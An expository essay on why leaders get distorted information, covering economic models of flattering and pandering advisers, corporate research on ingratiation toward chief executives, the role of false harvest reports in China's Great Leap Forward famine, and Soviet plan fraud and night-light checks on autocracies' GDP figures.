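The honest analyst in this model cares only about good policy. But a president who suspects her of bias will discount her advice next time, so she has a reason to lie now to be believed later. With these numbers, and Morris's assumption that losses grow with the square of the policy error, she does better by lying only if the later decision matters about 14 times as much as this one. That condition is hard to meet when the two decisions are similar, but easier when an adviser gives up a small point before a big one.

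If honest analysts start to lie, the president learns less from a recommendation of "no change". Morris shows that when honest advisers care enough about their reputation, the president learns nothing from any recommendation. But fear of suspicion also makes biased advisers moderate their advice, and a record of past advice helps the president identify them. Either benefit can outweigh the harm, so Morris doesn't conclude that presidents should ignore reputations.

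### Experts who want to look well informed

Advisers may also worry about seeming ignorant. Economists study this in models of reputational cheap talk, in which experts can say anything without direct penalty but want to appear accurate.

Suppose a ruler thinks a neighbour is as likely to attack as not. Half of intelligence chiefs have evidence that is right 90 percent of the time, and the other half have evidence that is right 60 percent of the time. If the ruler believed claims of 90 percent certainty, chiefs with the weaker evidence would make them too, to look well informed. One false alarm wouldn't expose them, since even the better evidence is wrong 10 percent of the time.

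The ruler should therefore ignore claims of certainty and treat every warning as 75 percent likely to be right. If mobilizing the army makes sense only when an attack is at least 80 percent likely, the ruler will not act on any warning, even those that are 90 percent reliable. A long record of forecasts would show whose claims of certainty to trust, but few rulers see enough wars to compile one.

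### Recommending what the ruler will accept

Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013) studies an adviser who has no reputation to protect but needs the principal to act. In a version of their example, a minister wants the ruler to fund a port or a road. The port is worth either 1 or 7 and the road either 4 or 6, with equal chances, and only the minister knows the true values. The ruler can also keep the money, which is worth 5.2 to the ruler and nothing to the minister. The minister and the ruler agree about everything else.

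If the minister always recommended the better project, a recommended port would be worth 7 on average and a recommended road 5. The ruler would fund the port but refuse the road. So if the port is worth 1 and the road 4, the minister has a reason to recommend the port, because the minister prefers a poor port to no project at all.

In equilibrium, the minister does this a third of the time. This makes a recommendation of the road more credible, because the minister recommends the road less often when it is worth only 4. The ruler always funds a recommended port and funds a recommended road a quarter of the time.

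The ruler gets 5.75 on average. If keeping the money were worth only 5, the ruler could accept every recommendation, the minister would be honest, and the ruler would get 6. The ruler is therefore worse off when keeping the money is worth more, because the ruler is then harder to persuade. The ruler could also get 6 by letting the minister decide. Che and colleagues prove that, in their model, letting the minister decide is always better for the ruler than asking for advice that involves pandering. This result depends on the ruler and minister agreeing about which project is better, and many rulers and ministers disagree.

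### Loyal or competent?

Rulers also choose who advises them. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin use a model of dictators and their viziers to explain why a ruler might prefer a less able adviser.

A vizier who is competent enough to warn the ruler of a serious threat also has more to gain from betrayal. Suppose every plot against the ruler fails unless the vizier joins. With the vizier's help, half of all plots are strong and succeed 90 percent of the time, and the other half are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. The vizier's payoff is 6 for loyalty, 10 for a successful betrayal and 0 for a failed one. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones expects 5 from joining, and so stays loyal. A competent vizier can tell them apart and joins only the strong ones, for an expected payoff of 9.

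The ruler could keep the competent vizier by paying more than 9. This is harder for a weak ruler, whose promises are worth little because someone else may soon be in power. The model therefore implies that the rulers in most danger will have the advisers least able to recognize it. The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a column by one of the model's creators, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but no precise estimates.

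*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models subordinates who choose how loyal to be, and their loyalty determines the dictator's chance of survival. A competent subordinate with good outside options, meaning good prospects under the next ruler, has less reason to protect the current one.

A dictator's ministers may be mediocre because the dictator appointed friends out of affection or because talented people refused to serve, so their mediocrity would not confirm either model. A better test would be whether the same ruler appoints less able people when a coup becomes more likely. In companies, researchers have measured deference itself and tracked what happened to the people who showed it, although a chief executive has less to fear from a clever subordinate than a dictator does.

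### Deference as a way onto the board

A company's outside directors, who don't work for it, are supposed to supervise its chief executive. Many are executives at other companies, and chief executives often recommend candidates for the outside boards they sit on. *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (Westphal and Stern, 2006) surveyed managers and chief executives at large US companies. It examined 1,478 pairings, each matching a manager who had no outside board seat with a board on which that manager's chief executive sat.

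A manager who challenged the chief executive one time fewer in a year than the average manager, gave two more compliments and did one more personal favour was 64 percent more likely to join the board within two years. About 9 percent of the pairings led to a board seat, so a 64 percent increase would raise the chance to about 15 percent.

Flattery did not significantly improve a manager's chances of joining boards where the chief executive had no connection, and its effect disappeared once Westphal and Stern accounted for the chief executive's recommendations. These results suggest that flatterers did not succeed simply because they were more capable or more sociable. Managers who deferred to their own chief executive also tended to defer to the one they were later supposed to supervise (a correlation of 0.42).

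Directors who supervise the chief executive can be excluded by their peers. Westphal and Stern describe earlier research in which directors who had helped to limit a chief executive's power were invited to fewer informal meetings, and directors at other firms asked for their advice less often. In a later study by the same pair, 760 outside directors reported on their own and each other's behaviour. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) lists deferring to the chief executive's judgement among the norms of their boards, and Emerald Group Publishing reports that directors gained more from currying favour with fellow directors than from involvement in governance.

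### What flattery does to a chief executive

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) studied 451 US chief executives and surveyed 3,135 managers and directors who dealt with them. In one year, the average colleague exaggerated praise of the chief executive's strategic insight 3.6 times and overstated agreement on strategy 3.3 times. The chief executives' own counts of compliments and agreement closely matched those of their colleagues.

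To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues compared how chief executives rated their own judgement and leadership with how the executives' colleagues rated them on the same scale. Chief executives who received more flattery tended to be more overconfident (a correlation of 0.24) and to make fewer changes over the next two years to their firm's strategy (−0.29), measured by how the firm divided its spending and how many product markets it served. These relationships are modest, since a correlation of −0.29 accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in strategic change.

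Overconfidence was most strongly linked to inaction when the firm was doing badly, and firms that changed less tended to go on doing badly. Through this chain, Park and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in flattery raised the chance of dismissal by 64 percent at poorly performing firms. (The match with the figure for board seats is a coincidence.)

Flattery and overconfidence may also be correlated because overconfident people attract flattery. The results held when Park and coauthors allowed for earlier overconfidence, using the 313 chief executives for whom they had two consecutive years of ratings. Colleagues' survey ratings of their chief executives were also unrelated to how much they flattered them, so flattered chief executives don't seem to have been worse at the job from the start. But the study was observational, and other differences between the firms may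 have contributed to the results.

Chief executives who received more flattery heard from colleagues about poor results, competitive threats and unhappy investors about as often as other chief executives did. Flattery seems to have changed how they interpreted the news, perhaps by leading them to blame the industry or their subordinates instead of the strategy. Mao's problem with local officials, by contrast, was that much of the bad news never reached the top, as the next section describes.

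A leader can't count on a flatterer's loyalty either. *Study*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports on a survey of 3,895 pairs of chief executives and senior managers. Managers who flattered the chief executive could come to resent doing so, and some then criticized the chief executive to the press.

### Dissenters, outsiders and anonymous reports

Some leaders appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option the group prefers. This should make criticism safer, because an assigned objection is no evidence of disloyalty, but it also makes the objection weak evidence that anything is wrong. *Head above the parapet* (Oc, Bashshur and Moore, 2019) summarizes research by Schwenk in which devil's advocates helped groups make better decisions by challenging assumptions and raising alternatives. However, most research on lone dissenters concerns groups of near equals, whose members have less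 to fear from one another than a minister has from a ruler.

Oc and colleagues also describe experiments in which a leader repeatedly divided money with subordinates, who then commented on the division. Leaders who heard only praise took more for themselves over time. Those who heard complaints when they took too much felt guilty and took less in later rounds. This supports the case for candid subordinates, but these leaders already knew how much they had taken, whereas a chief executive with a failing strategy has to accept a judgement that may be wrong.

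In Henretty's interview *Mirror, mirror* (2012), Ithai Stern, who worked on both studies of flattery, advises leaders to consult people who don't depend on them, as US presidents consult former presidents. He says this advice is not part of his research, but the data give it some support. Chief executives who more often sought advice from people who were not their friends, or who had a different professional background, changed strategy more. They may have sought that advice because they were already open to change. Consulting people outside the company is not enough, since most of the flattery in the study came from managers and directors at other firms, who could still hope for a recommendation.

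Morris's model provides an argument for anonymous reporting. If the president couldn't tell which analyst had made a recommendation, honest analysts would have no reputation to protect and would tell the truth. The president would then put the chance that better relations are the right policy at 63 percent after a recommendation in favour and 10 percent after one against, which is much better than staying at 50 percent. But biased analysts would have no reason to hold back, and the president would never find out who they were.

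None of these methods helps a leader who has already decided. Westphal and Zhu (2021) studied companies with programmes that invited wider participation in strategic decisions, and found that a large majority chose a strategy before asking for input on it. Security analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for investors, still thought better of firms that told them about such programmes. When chief executives stressed the programmes' crowdsourcing technology one standard deviation more, analysts' earnings forecasts were about 33 percent higher. The chief executives wanted the analysts' approval and could win it by asking for advice they did not use.

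## How did false harvest reports deepen the famine of the Great Leap Forward?

In 1958 Mao Zedong, who led China's ruling Communist Party, began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise farm and factory output. Local officials reported implausibly large harvests, but actual harvests fell in 1959 and 1960, and more people starved than in any other famine on record.

Estimates of the death toll differ widely. Meng, Qian and Yared (2010), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, give a range of 17 to 30 million. He and Wu (2025), in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, put it at about 30 million, or 5 percent of the population. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, cite earlier estimates of 16 to 30 million. Their own yearly figures, calculated from official death rates, add up to about 17 million deaths, more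 than 10 million of them in 1960. The government understated deaths for political reasons, so the lowest estimates are probably too low.

Other causes first reduced the harvest, but false reports deepened the famine. They led the state to take more grain from the villages in 1959 although the harvest was falling, sell a record amount abroad, and delay systematic relief until 1961.

### What happened to cautious officials

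In 1957 Mao invited open criticism of the Party and then punished the people who offered it. The Anti-Rightist Campaign, which began that June, labelled nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent them to labour camps and collective farms. According to He and Wu, people were labelled mainly for criticising official policy, especially the state's grain purchases.

That November Mao declared that China would overtake Britain within 15 years. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, the senior leaders in charge of economic planning, had argued for a slower pace, and in 1958 Mao made them confess their mistakes in public. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan province, lost his post for being cautious. Ke Qingshi, who strongly supported Mao, won a seat on the Politburo, the Party's top committee. Any official who doubted the new targets now knew Mao's opinion and knew they could be punished for contradicting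 it.

Mao had few other ways to learn about the harvest. The state had closed private grain markets in 1953, so a shortage could not show up as higher prices. Newspapers celebrated record yields, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The national statistics bureau had no local offices. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real figures in case the central government asked for them later, according to Fan and colleagues' account of his memoirs.

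Reports also travelled upward one level at a time, so each level could inflate the harvest figure. If a commune, a county, a prefecture and a province each add 20 percent, Beijing receives a figure 107 percent too high.

### From record yields to empty kitchens

On June 8, 1958, a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September, Qinghai province was claiming 64 tonnes. The highest claim for rice rose from about 25 tonnes per hectare in July to about 450 in September, in Guangdong. China's actual average yield for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare. People called these claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

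Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 harvests that 22 provinces reported with later, corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated.

| Province | Reported harvest (million tonnes) | Actual harvest (million tonnes) | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 308% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83% |
| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13% |
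| All 22 provinces | 417 | 186 | 125% |

These claims determined how much grain farmers owed. From 1955 to 1957, the state based quotas on past yields and kept them fixed. In 1958, it began basing them on estimates of the coming harvest, and it wanted 80 to 90 percent of the grain farmers did not need themselves.

Suppose a village harvests 250 kilograms of grain per person, needs 200 for food, seed and animals, and must hand over 80 percent of the surplus its officials report. If they report the true harvest, the state takes 40 kilograms and leaves 210. If they report a harvest of 325, the state takes 100 and leaves 150, so an exaggeration of 30 percent is enough to cause hunger. If they report double the true harvest, the state takes 240 and leaves 10.

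Local officials who could not find the grain they had reported accused farmers of hiding it. They searched homes, detained heads of households and withheld rations. According to figures from the economists Wei Li and Dennis Tao Yang, cited by He and Wu, the state took 40 percent more grain nationwide in 1959 than in 1957, although output had fallen by 13 percent.

Belief in the surplus also made later harvests smaller. Mao and other leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed sowing less land to keep the soil fertile. The area planted with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. More than 23 million rural workers moved to the cities in 1959 and 1960.

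Net grain exports reached 4.2 million tonnes in 1959, the most in any year from 1954 to 1966, and were still 2.7 million in 1960. The 1959 exports would have fed 25 million people for a year at 165 kilograms each, the lowest official ration for an adult in a city. State granaries held another 16.5 million tonnes in 1960. Using county data, Kasahara and Li (2017) found that increases in grain exports raised death rates substantially.

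### Who knew in 1959?

Nobody has a record of what each level of government believed about the famine while it was happening, so Fan and colleagues infer it from what officials did with the grain they controlled. They call this method "revealed knowledge".

The central government decided how much grain each province sent to other provinces or abroad. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the remaining grain to sell back to the countryside, where most of the deaths occurred. A central government that knew about the famine should have taken less grain from the worst-hit provinces, and provincial officials who knew about it should have sold more back to the countryside.

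The table shows how each responded, in tonnes of grain, for every 100 tonnes that a province's harvest fell below its average for 1955 to 1957.

| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province | Change in grain sold back to the countryside |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3* | +13 |
| 1959 | +4* | +15 |
| 1960 | −4* | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |
| 1962 | −18 | 0* |

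*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined harvests in several provinces, the central government took much less grain from provinces that had lost part of their crop. It did not do so in 1959 or 1960, the two worst years of the famine, and resumed only in 1961. Provinces sold more grain back throughout. Fan and colleagues also find this delay when they measure the famine by death rates, births, or a 1988 survey in which about 460,000 women reported the children they had lost.

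Provincial officials thus seem to have known about the shortage at least a year before the central government acted on it. Much of the grain they handed out came from central government granaries, and a vice premier later said that local officials commonly used this grain without telling Beijing. They were willing to take some risk to feed people as long as they could hide it, but the need to hide it also kept the help small.

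The test has a weakness. The rules of 1958 fixed what each province owed the central government at 1957 levels unless there was a catastrophe, so a government that knew about the famine but insisted on its contracts would have produced the same pattern in the middle column. The other decisions of 1959 are harder to explain this way, because no contract with the provinces required China to sow less land or export more grain than ever.

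### Fear, ambition and written targets

The Anti-Rightist Campaign was harsher in some counties than in others, so researchers can test whether fear made officials exaggerate. He and Wu found the number of people purged in 1,389 counties, about 180 on average, and examined how much grain collection and deaths rose in each county during the Leap. A county with 226 victims (the 75th percentile) was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 (the 25th percentile) to leave its people less than 165 kilograms of grain each. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand, compared with 26 in the county with fewer victims.

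The evidence on exaggeration itself is weaker. He and Wu searched the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and matched 1,888 record yields to the counties that announced them. The same difference in the number of victims raised a county's chance of announcing a record in a given year by only about 2 percentage points, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. The newspaper's editors also chose which records to print, so this measure misses many false reports.

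Several checks count against the possibility that other differences between counties explain the link between harsher purges and the famine. Heavily and lightly purged counties followed similar paths before 1957. Two earlier campaigns of repression, unrelated to grain policy, show no such link. The results also hold in counties where a new Party secretary took over after the purge, so they don't just reflect zealous leaders who carried out both the purge and the Great Leap.

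He and Wu also compare counties on either side of the line that separated Communist from Nationalist territory during the civil war of the 1940s. Counties just south of the line, which the Communists took later, had almost twice as many purge victims, and their death rates in 1960 were about 22 percent higher. Southern counties had kept more grain than northern ones before the purge, but kept less afterwards. This is evidence that the purge raised death rates, provided the line did not affect deaths in 1960 in any other way. But officials in former Nationalist areas may have felt they had to prove their loyalty even without a purge.

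The number of purge victims in a county averaged less than 8 percent of the number of Party members there, and victims were often chosen arbitrarily. The purge therefore probably did more to frighten the remaining officials than to replace doubters with believers.

Ambition could have had the same effect as fear. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternate members, one rank lower. Alternates had a lot to gain from promotion, while full members had little chance of rising further. They reported that excess grain procurement was about 3 percent higher under alternates and that 1.11 more people per thousand died. They wrote that rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

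Those numbers are not safe to use. In an *Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. They refer readers to two 2014 papers that discuss the problems. One is a critique by Dali Yang and two colleagues. The other is *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), in which Kung, who co-wrote the original article, used a different method, comparing leaders who ranked close to the line between alternate and full members. The difference in procurement between these leaders was three times as large as the average difference between all alternates and all full members. Kung's result gives the idea some support, but how much ambition added to the death toll remains unknown.

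Officials knew what Beijing wanted to hear because, starting in 1958, the central government gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location. Every target was unrealistically high. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2022) compares neighboring counties with different targets and finds that higher targets led to excessive procurement and then to more deaths. It estimates that a target one standard deviation higher raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand. That effect is very large, since the average county's death rate in He and Wu's data rose from between 10 and 13 per thousand in normal years to 28 in 1960.

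Officials who are given a written target are in much the same position as a worker in Prendergast's model of yes-men who knows the supervisor's opinion exactly. That worker's report is worthless because the worker can simply repeat the opinion.

### How much difference would the truth have made?

According to Meng and colleagues, China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its population needed for subsistence, even after production per person fell by 15 percent. They also found that regions that grew more food per person had higher death rates, the reverse of the usual pattern. They explain both findings by a procurement system that could not adjust to new information, an explanation that does not depend on anyone lying.

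In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year, region A grows 225 tonnes and region B grows 150. One year in five, both harvests are 20 percent smaller. The government wants everyone to have the same amount on average, so it takes 96 tonnes from A and 24 from B every year and gives the city 120. The first two rows of the table show the result. The third shows what could happen if the government knew the harvest was poor and shared it equally. In the fourth, officials report a harvest 10 percent above normal when it is 20 percent below, and the government believes them.

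| Situation | Food left in A | Food left in B | Food in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest, fixed quotas | 129 | 126 | 120 |
| Poor harvest, fixed quotas | 84 | 96 | 120 |
| Poor harvest, government knows | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Poor harvest, officials report a record | 70 | 92.5 | 137.5 |

Fixed quotas alone are enough to cause hunger, and they cause more of it in the region that grows more food. False reports worsen the hunger and leave the city with more grain than it would have in a normal year.

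Fan and colleagues object that the real system was not so rigid. Procurement rose and fell with provincial harvests in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. After the floods of 1954, for example, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province 0.45 million tonnes, although Hubei normally supplied grain to others. The objection is a good one, but a flood is easier to respond to. Unlike a poor harvest across the whole country after a year of boasting, a flood is visible to everyone, requires no official to admit failure, and leaves other provinces with grain to spare.

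The two explanations also overlap. Meng and colleagues give several reasons why quotas couldn't adjust, including poor transport, too few administrators and the lack of any incentive to report production truthfully. They accept that false reports could have made the famine worse.

Neither explanation does much to show why the harvest fell in the first place. In *China's Great Leap Forward or Backward*, An, Li and Yang blame central planning as a whole. The government expected collective farms to be far more productive than they were, so it moved huge amounts of labour from farming to industry and took too much grain from the farmers who remained. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958. Li and Yang later added that the famine lasted partly because, after the first winter, farmers were too weak to work well and people had eaten seed needed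 for the next crop.

Mao made these decisions because he already believed that collective farming would greatly increase harvests, and officials then sent him false reports that supported this belief. The reports had their main effect after the decisions, when accurate figures might have led him to stop.

Kasahara and Li, cited by He and Wu, estimate that 27 percent fewer people would have died from the famine in 1960 if the procurement policy of 1957 had still applied. Procurement was therefore only part of the disaster. But the harm from false reports could exceed this figure, because they also affected how much land farmers sowed and delayed relief.

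The events of 1961 suggest that earlier relief would have saved many more lives. That year the central government cut procurement, imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain and began sending workers back to the villages. Deaths from the famine fell from about 10.1 million to 2.1 million, although the average amount of food left in the countryside was lower than in any of the three previous years. Deaths may have fallen partly because many of the weakest people had already died.

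### A ruler who did not discount enough

The rational supervisor in Prendergast's model takes flattery into account and so avoids systematic error. If China's leaders had adjusted the harvest reports for flattery, they would still have made mistakes, but they would not have planned for a huge surplus in a year of shortage.

In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, sent Mao an estimate that explicitly allowed for exaggeration. Tan expected a national harvest of 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Tan's estimate was still higher than the combined claims of the 22 provinces in the earlier table, though he may have seen larger claims. He also had a reason to keep his correction small, because he worked for Mao, who had just humbled two senior colleagues for excessive caution.

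Correcting for the average exaggeration would have prevented only some of the errors, because provinces exaggerated by different amounts. The 22 provinces together reported about 2.25 times their real harvest. Dividing every claim by 2.25 gives the right total, but it credits Shandong with 22 million tonnes instead of 12 and Jilin with 2.7 million instead of 5.3. The central government would have sent help to Jilin and demanded grain from Shandong, although Shandong was among the harder-hit provinces and Jilin suffered only a modest famine. To know where people were starving, Beijing needed a source other than the officials it was judging.

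According to Fan and colleagues, Mao failed to discount the reports because of wishful thinking, which Prendergast's model leaves out. Mao grew up in a farming family and knew the reports were exaggerated, but he apparently did not know that real harvests were falling. The exaggeration was also useful to him, because he thought competition over record yields was good for morale and, according to He and Wu, the records helped him silence colleagues who opposed the Leap.

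Fan and colleagues think it unlikely that Mao knew about the famine and accepted the deaths for the sake of industrializing. They argue that peasants were the Party's main support, that famine had helped to bring down earlier dynasties, and that Mao reversed most of his policies once the scale of the disaster was clear. The first two arguments show only that ignoring a famine would have been dangerous for him. The cut in sown land is better evidence that he didn't know, since a leader who knew that grain was short and wanted to feed industrial workers would have had no reason to grow less of it.

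The leadership probably did not know how many people were dying in 1959, but Mao had been warned that the harvest figures were false. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a long letter that criticized the Leap and the false reports of high yields, though it did not mention famine. Mao purged him, and local officials went on reporting large harvests. A few did report grain shortages that year. The central government told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

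Between October 1959 and April 1960 at least a million people died in Xinyang, a single prefecture in Henan, where officials hid the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it only in late October 1960. He then sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the Party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan and found out how false the harvest figures had been.

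## Do audits and outside data stop officials from inflating their figures?

Mao found out about the famine by sending people to look. Soviet leaders had permanent agencies for planning, statistics, party discipline and policing that were supposed to tell them the truth about everyone else. These agencies uncovered some very large frauds, but false reports remained so common that Russian had a word for them, *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) used court and Communist Party records to study such frauds from 1943 to 1962.

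### What the plan rewarded

Every Soviet factory and farm had a plan, usually a quantity of output to deliver by a certain date. If a factory's monthly output fell even 1 percent short, its director lost a bonus typically worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary.

Directors also had a reason not to exceed their quotas by much. Suppose a factory can make 120 units a month and its quota is 100. If it delivers 120, planners may raise the quota to 120, and the next late shipment of steel will cost the director the bonus. If it delivers 100 and hides the spare capacity, it can lose 15 percent of its potential output and still meet the plan. Managers therefore understated their capacity when planners were setting quotas, and if they later fell short, they overstated their output. In the 16 cases where Harrison found the figure, every manager claimed at least 100 percent of the plan, but the median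 claim was only 100.9 percent.

Plans also rewarded the wrong kind of output. In the last days of 1960, leaders of the city of Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked things like floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. Repairing the housing declared complete in the previous two years had cost 27 million rubles.

The table shows the methods that Party investigators found. Harrison could not classify 31 further cases. The average sizes come from very few cases, and the average in the first row comes from only one.

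| Method | What the manager did | Cases | Average size, as a share of a year's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | Used undeclared land, workers or machines | 5 | 3% |
| Borrowing from the buyer | Reported goods that would be finished later | 21 | 7% |
| Simple fraud | Reported goods that were shoddy, unfinished or imaginary | 15 | 17% |
| Joint scheme | Worked with the buyer to count goods twice or invent them | 23 | 18% |

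In 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan on time, counting output it still owed its buyer. It finished the work on September 15. The regional Party knew and told the director to catch up quietly. Moscow then awarded the factory third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

Joint schemes needed more people, more than 12 on average. In 1960, farms in one Ukrainian district "sold" the state 2,000 tonnes of potatoes for delivery the following spring, at 340 rubles a tonne. The potatoes never arrived, so the farms bought them back on paper at the retail price of 700 rubles a tonne. Both the farms and the state buyer had fulfilled their plans, but the farms had lost 720,000 rubles and industrial workers in eastern Ukraine went without the potatoes.

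### Rarely caught and lightly punished

A secret Soviet decree of July 1946 ordered a crackdown on plan fraud. The courts convicted 242 of the first 249 defendants and sentenced four people to death. But there were only 160 trials in a country of 200 million people, and by mid-1947 they had almost stopped. The Party's disciplinary body, the control commission, investigated only 101 complaints of plan fraud in the 20 years to 1962 and found 88 of them proven.

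Most fraud probably went undetected. Former Soviet officials described small falsehoods as routine and large ones as rare, but in the proven Party cases the inflation averaged 22 percent of the plan, and very few cases were small. Few trials involved rings of three to five people, and Harrison suggests that these rings avoided detection best because they had enough members to cover for one another but not so many that one was likely to talk. This is less certain than the other findings because it is inferred from missing cases.

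Even when investigators proved a fraud, four out of five Party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder. The penalty bore no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. Harrison gives several reasons for this leniency. Experienced managers were scarce, and superiors often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken the rules for personal gain or to get the job done. Evidence of past wrongdoing also made a subordinate easier to control. Local Party leaders were best placed to notice a fraud, but they often had a stake in it because their own careers depended on successful plans below them. If a plan was impossible, accepting a false report was easier than admitting that the plan was wrong.

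Whistle-blowers, meanwhile, could expect retaliation from the colleagues and bosses they had accused.

### Three years' meat in one

In 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to catch up with the United States in meat production. His model region was Ryazan, southeast of Moscow, whose plan for 1959 was 51,000 tonnes. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki, 2013) describes how the regional Party pledged 75,000 tonnes, and how one of Khrushchev's trusted aides arrived days later to ask for 150,000. Aleksei Larionov, the region's Party leader, agreed. *Pravda* put the pledge on its front page, and Khrushchev came to Ryazan to praise it.

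By October the region was running out of cattle. Larionov set up a "meat commission" that telephoned district leaders at night to demand more. In December he announced that Ryazan had delivered all 150,000 tonnes. Later investigations found where the meat had come from:

| Source | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Ryazan's own production | 60,000 |
| Meat and cattle bought elsewhere, including in Moscow shops | 39,500 |
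| Cattle counted but left on farms to fatten, some of them counted twice or invented | 31,200 |
| The same meat sold back to farms on paper and delivered again | 16,800 |

The purchases were legal, though they added nothing to the country's supply. Moscow had also approved leaving cattle on the farms. Only the paper sales were clearly fraud, and Gorlizki thinks the official figure for them is too low.

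Newspapers celebrated, and Khrushchev called Larionov a serious person who would never take on unrealistic obligations. Larionov then pledged 200,000 tonnes for 1960.

Inspectors had found evidence of fraud several times by then. In spring 1959 the Ministry of Agriculture discovered deception on 11 state farms. Larionov and two colleagues went to Moscow, and the investigation stopped. In October the statistical office of the Russian republic sent two officials to find out how 26,000 tonnes of meat had appeared in ten days, and Larionov had them recalled. When another inspector found irregularities in one district, Larionov had the inspector fired.

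In April 1960 Aleksei Evtiukhin, who worked in a district procurement office, wrote to Khrushchev describing the paper sales and asking, "Where is the meat?" The district's leader organized a meeting to denounce Evtiukhin as a drunkard and collected more than 60 signatures on a denial. Evtiukhin backed down. When Moscow received a convincing complaint about another district, about 60 people from that district signed a letter calling the complaint slander. Averkii Aristov, the senior Moscow official who had protected Larionov, later asked, "How could we not believe, when so many comrades had signed?" The signatures were weak evidence because they came from the district's leaders and people who depended on them.

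By the summer of 1960, more reports were leaking out than officials could suppress. Larionov killed himself on September 22, the day before he was due to lose his post. The region's collective farms owed about 350 million rubles. Khrushchev ordered investigations elsewhere, which led to the largest purge of regional leaders since Stalin's death, but nobody in Ryazan faced criminal charges.

Harrison points out that the fraud may have limited the damage. An honest attempt to deliver 150,000 tonnes would have meant slaughtering even more of the herd, leaving less meat for later years. Better checking would have helped only if Moscow had also been willing to lower the target.

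### A harsher boss and fewer lies

Kirov, a similar farming region, competed with Ryazan in the meat campaign. Its leader, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was at least as much of a bully as Larionov, but Kirov's 1959 figures included only 3,100 tonnes of cattle that were still on farms and less than 1,000 tonnes of sales that existed only on paper.

Gorlizki attributes the difference to trust among officials. Of the 18 district leaders Larionov relied on most in 1956, 15 were still in place in 1960. Many had cheated together on milk a few years earlier. Pcheliakov, by contrast, replaced 40 district leaders in 1954 and 1955 in a region with 42 districts. People who might soon lose their jobs had little reason to risk prosecution for him or to trust colleagues they barely knew. Many complained about him to Moscow instead, and some started their own inquiries into false reports.

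Two regions are weak evidence, and constant dismissals do harm of their own. Distrust among Kirov's officials made it harder to fake results, but the region still bought 37,000 of the 97,000 tonnes it delivered, and its leader, Pcheliakov, then pledged an impossible 180,000 tonnes for 1960 without consulting his colleagues.

In a larger fraud in the 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Soviet Uzbekistan reported huge amounts of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. The main investigation began only after Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, replaced him as Soviet leader. Having a leader who wanted to know the truth probably mattered more than any new method of checking.

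### Growth seen from space

The people who exposed the frauds in Ryazan and Kirov could be bullied, recalled or fired. Satellite measurements of light at night avoid that problem, because places generally get brighter as their economies grow and a government can't easily alter what a satellite records.

Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared growth in night-time light with growth in reported GDP, the total output of a country's economy. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported about 35 percent more growth than democracies. Where a democracy would report 2 percent growth, an autocracy with the same increase in light would report 2.7 percent.

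This is evidence of lying only if growth produces the same amount of light under both kinds of government. Autocracies might, for example, rely more on industries that add to GDP without adding much light. The gap remained after Martinez allowed for many such differences, including economic structure and level of development. It was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate. An earlier draft (Martinez 2017) found that the gap grew in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. The last result resembles what Soviet managers did when they hid capacity, because a government that still qualifies for aid has a reason not to look too rich.

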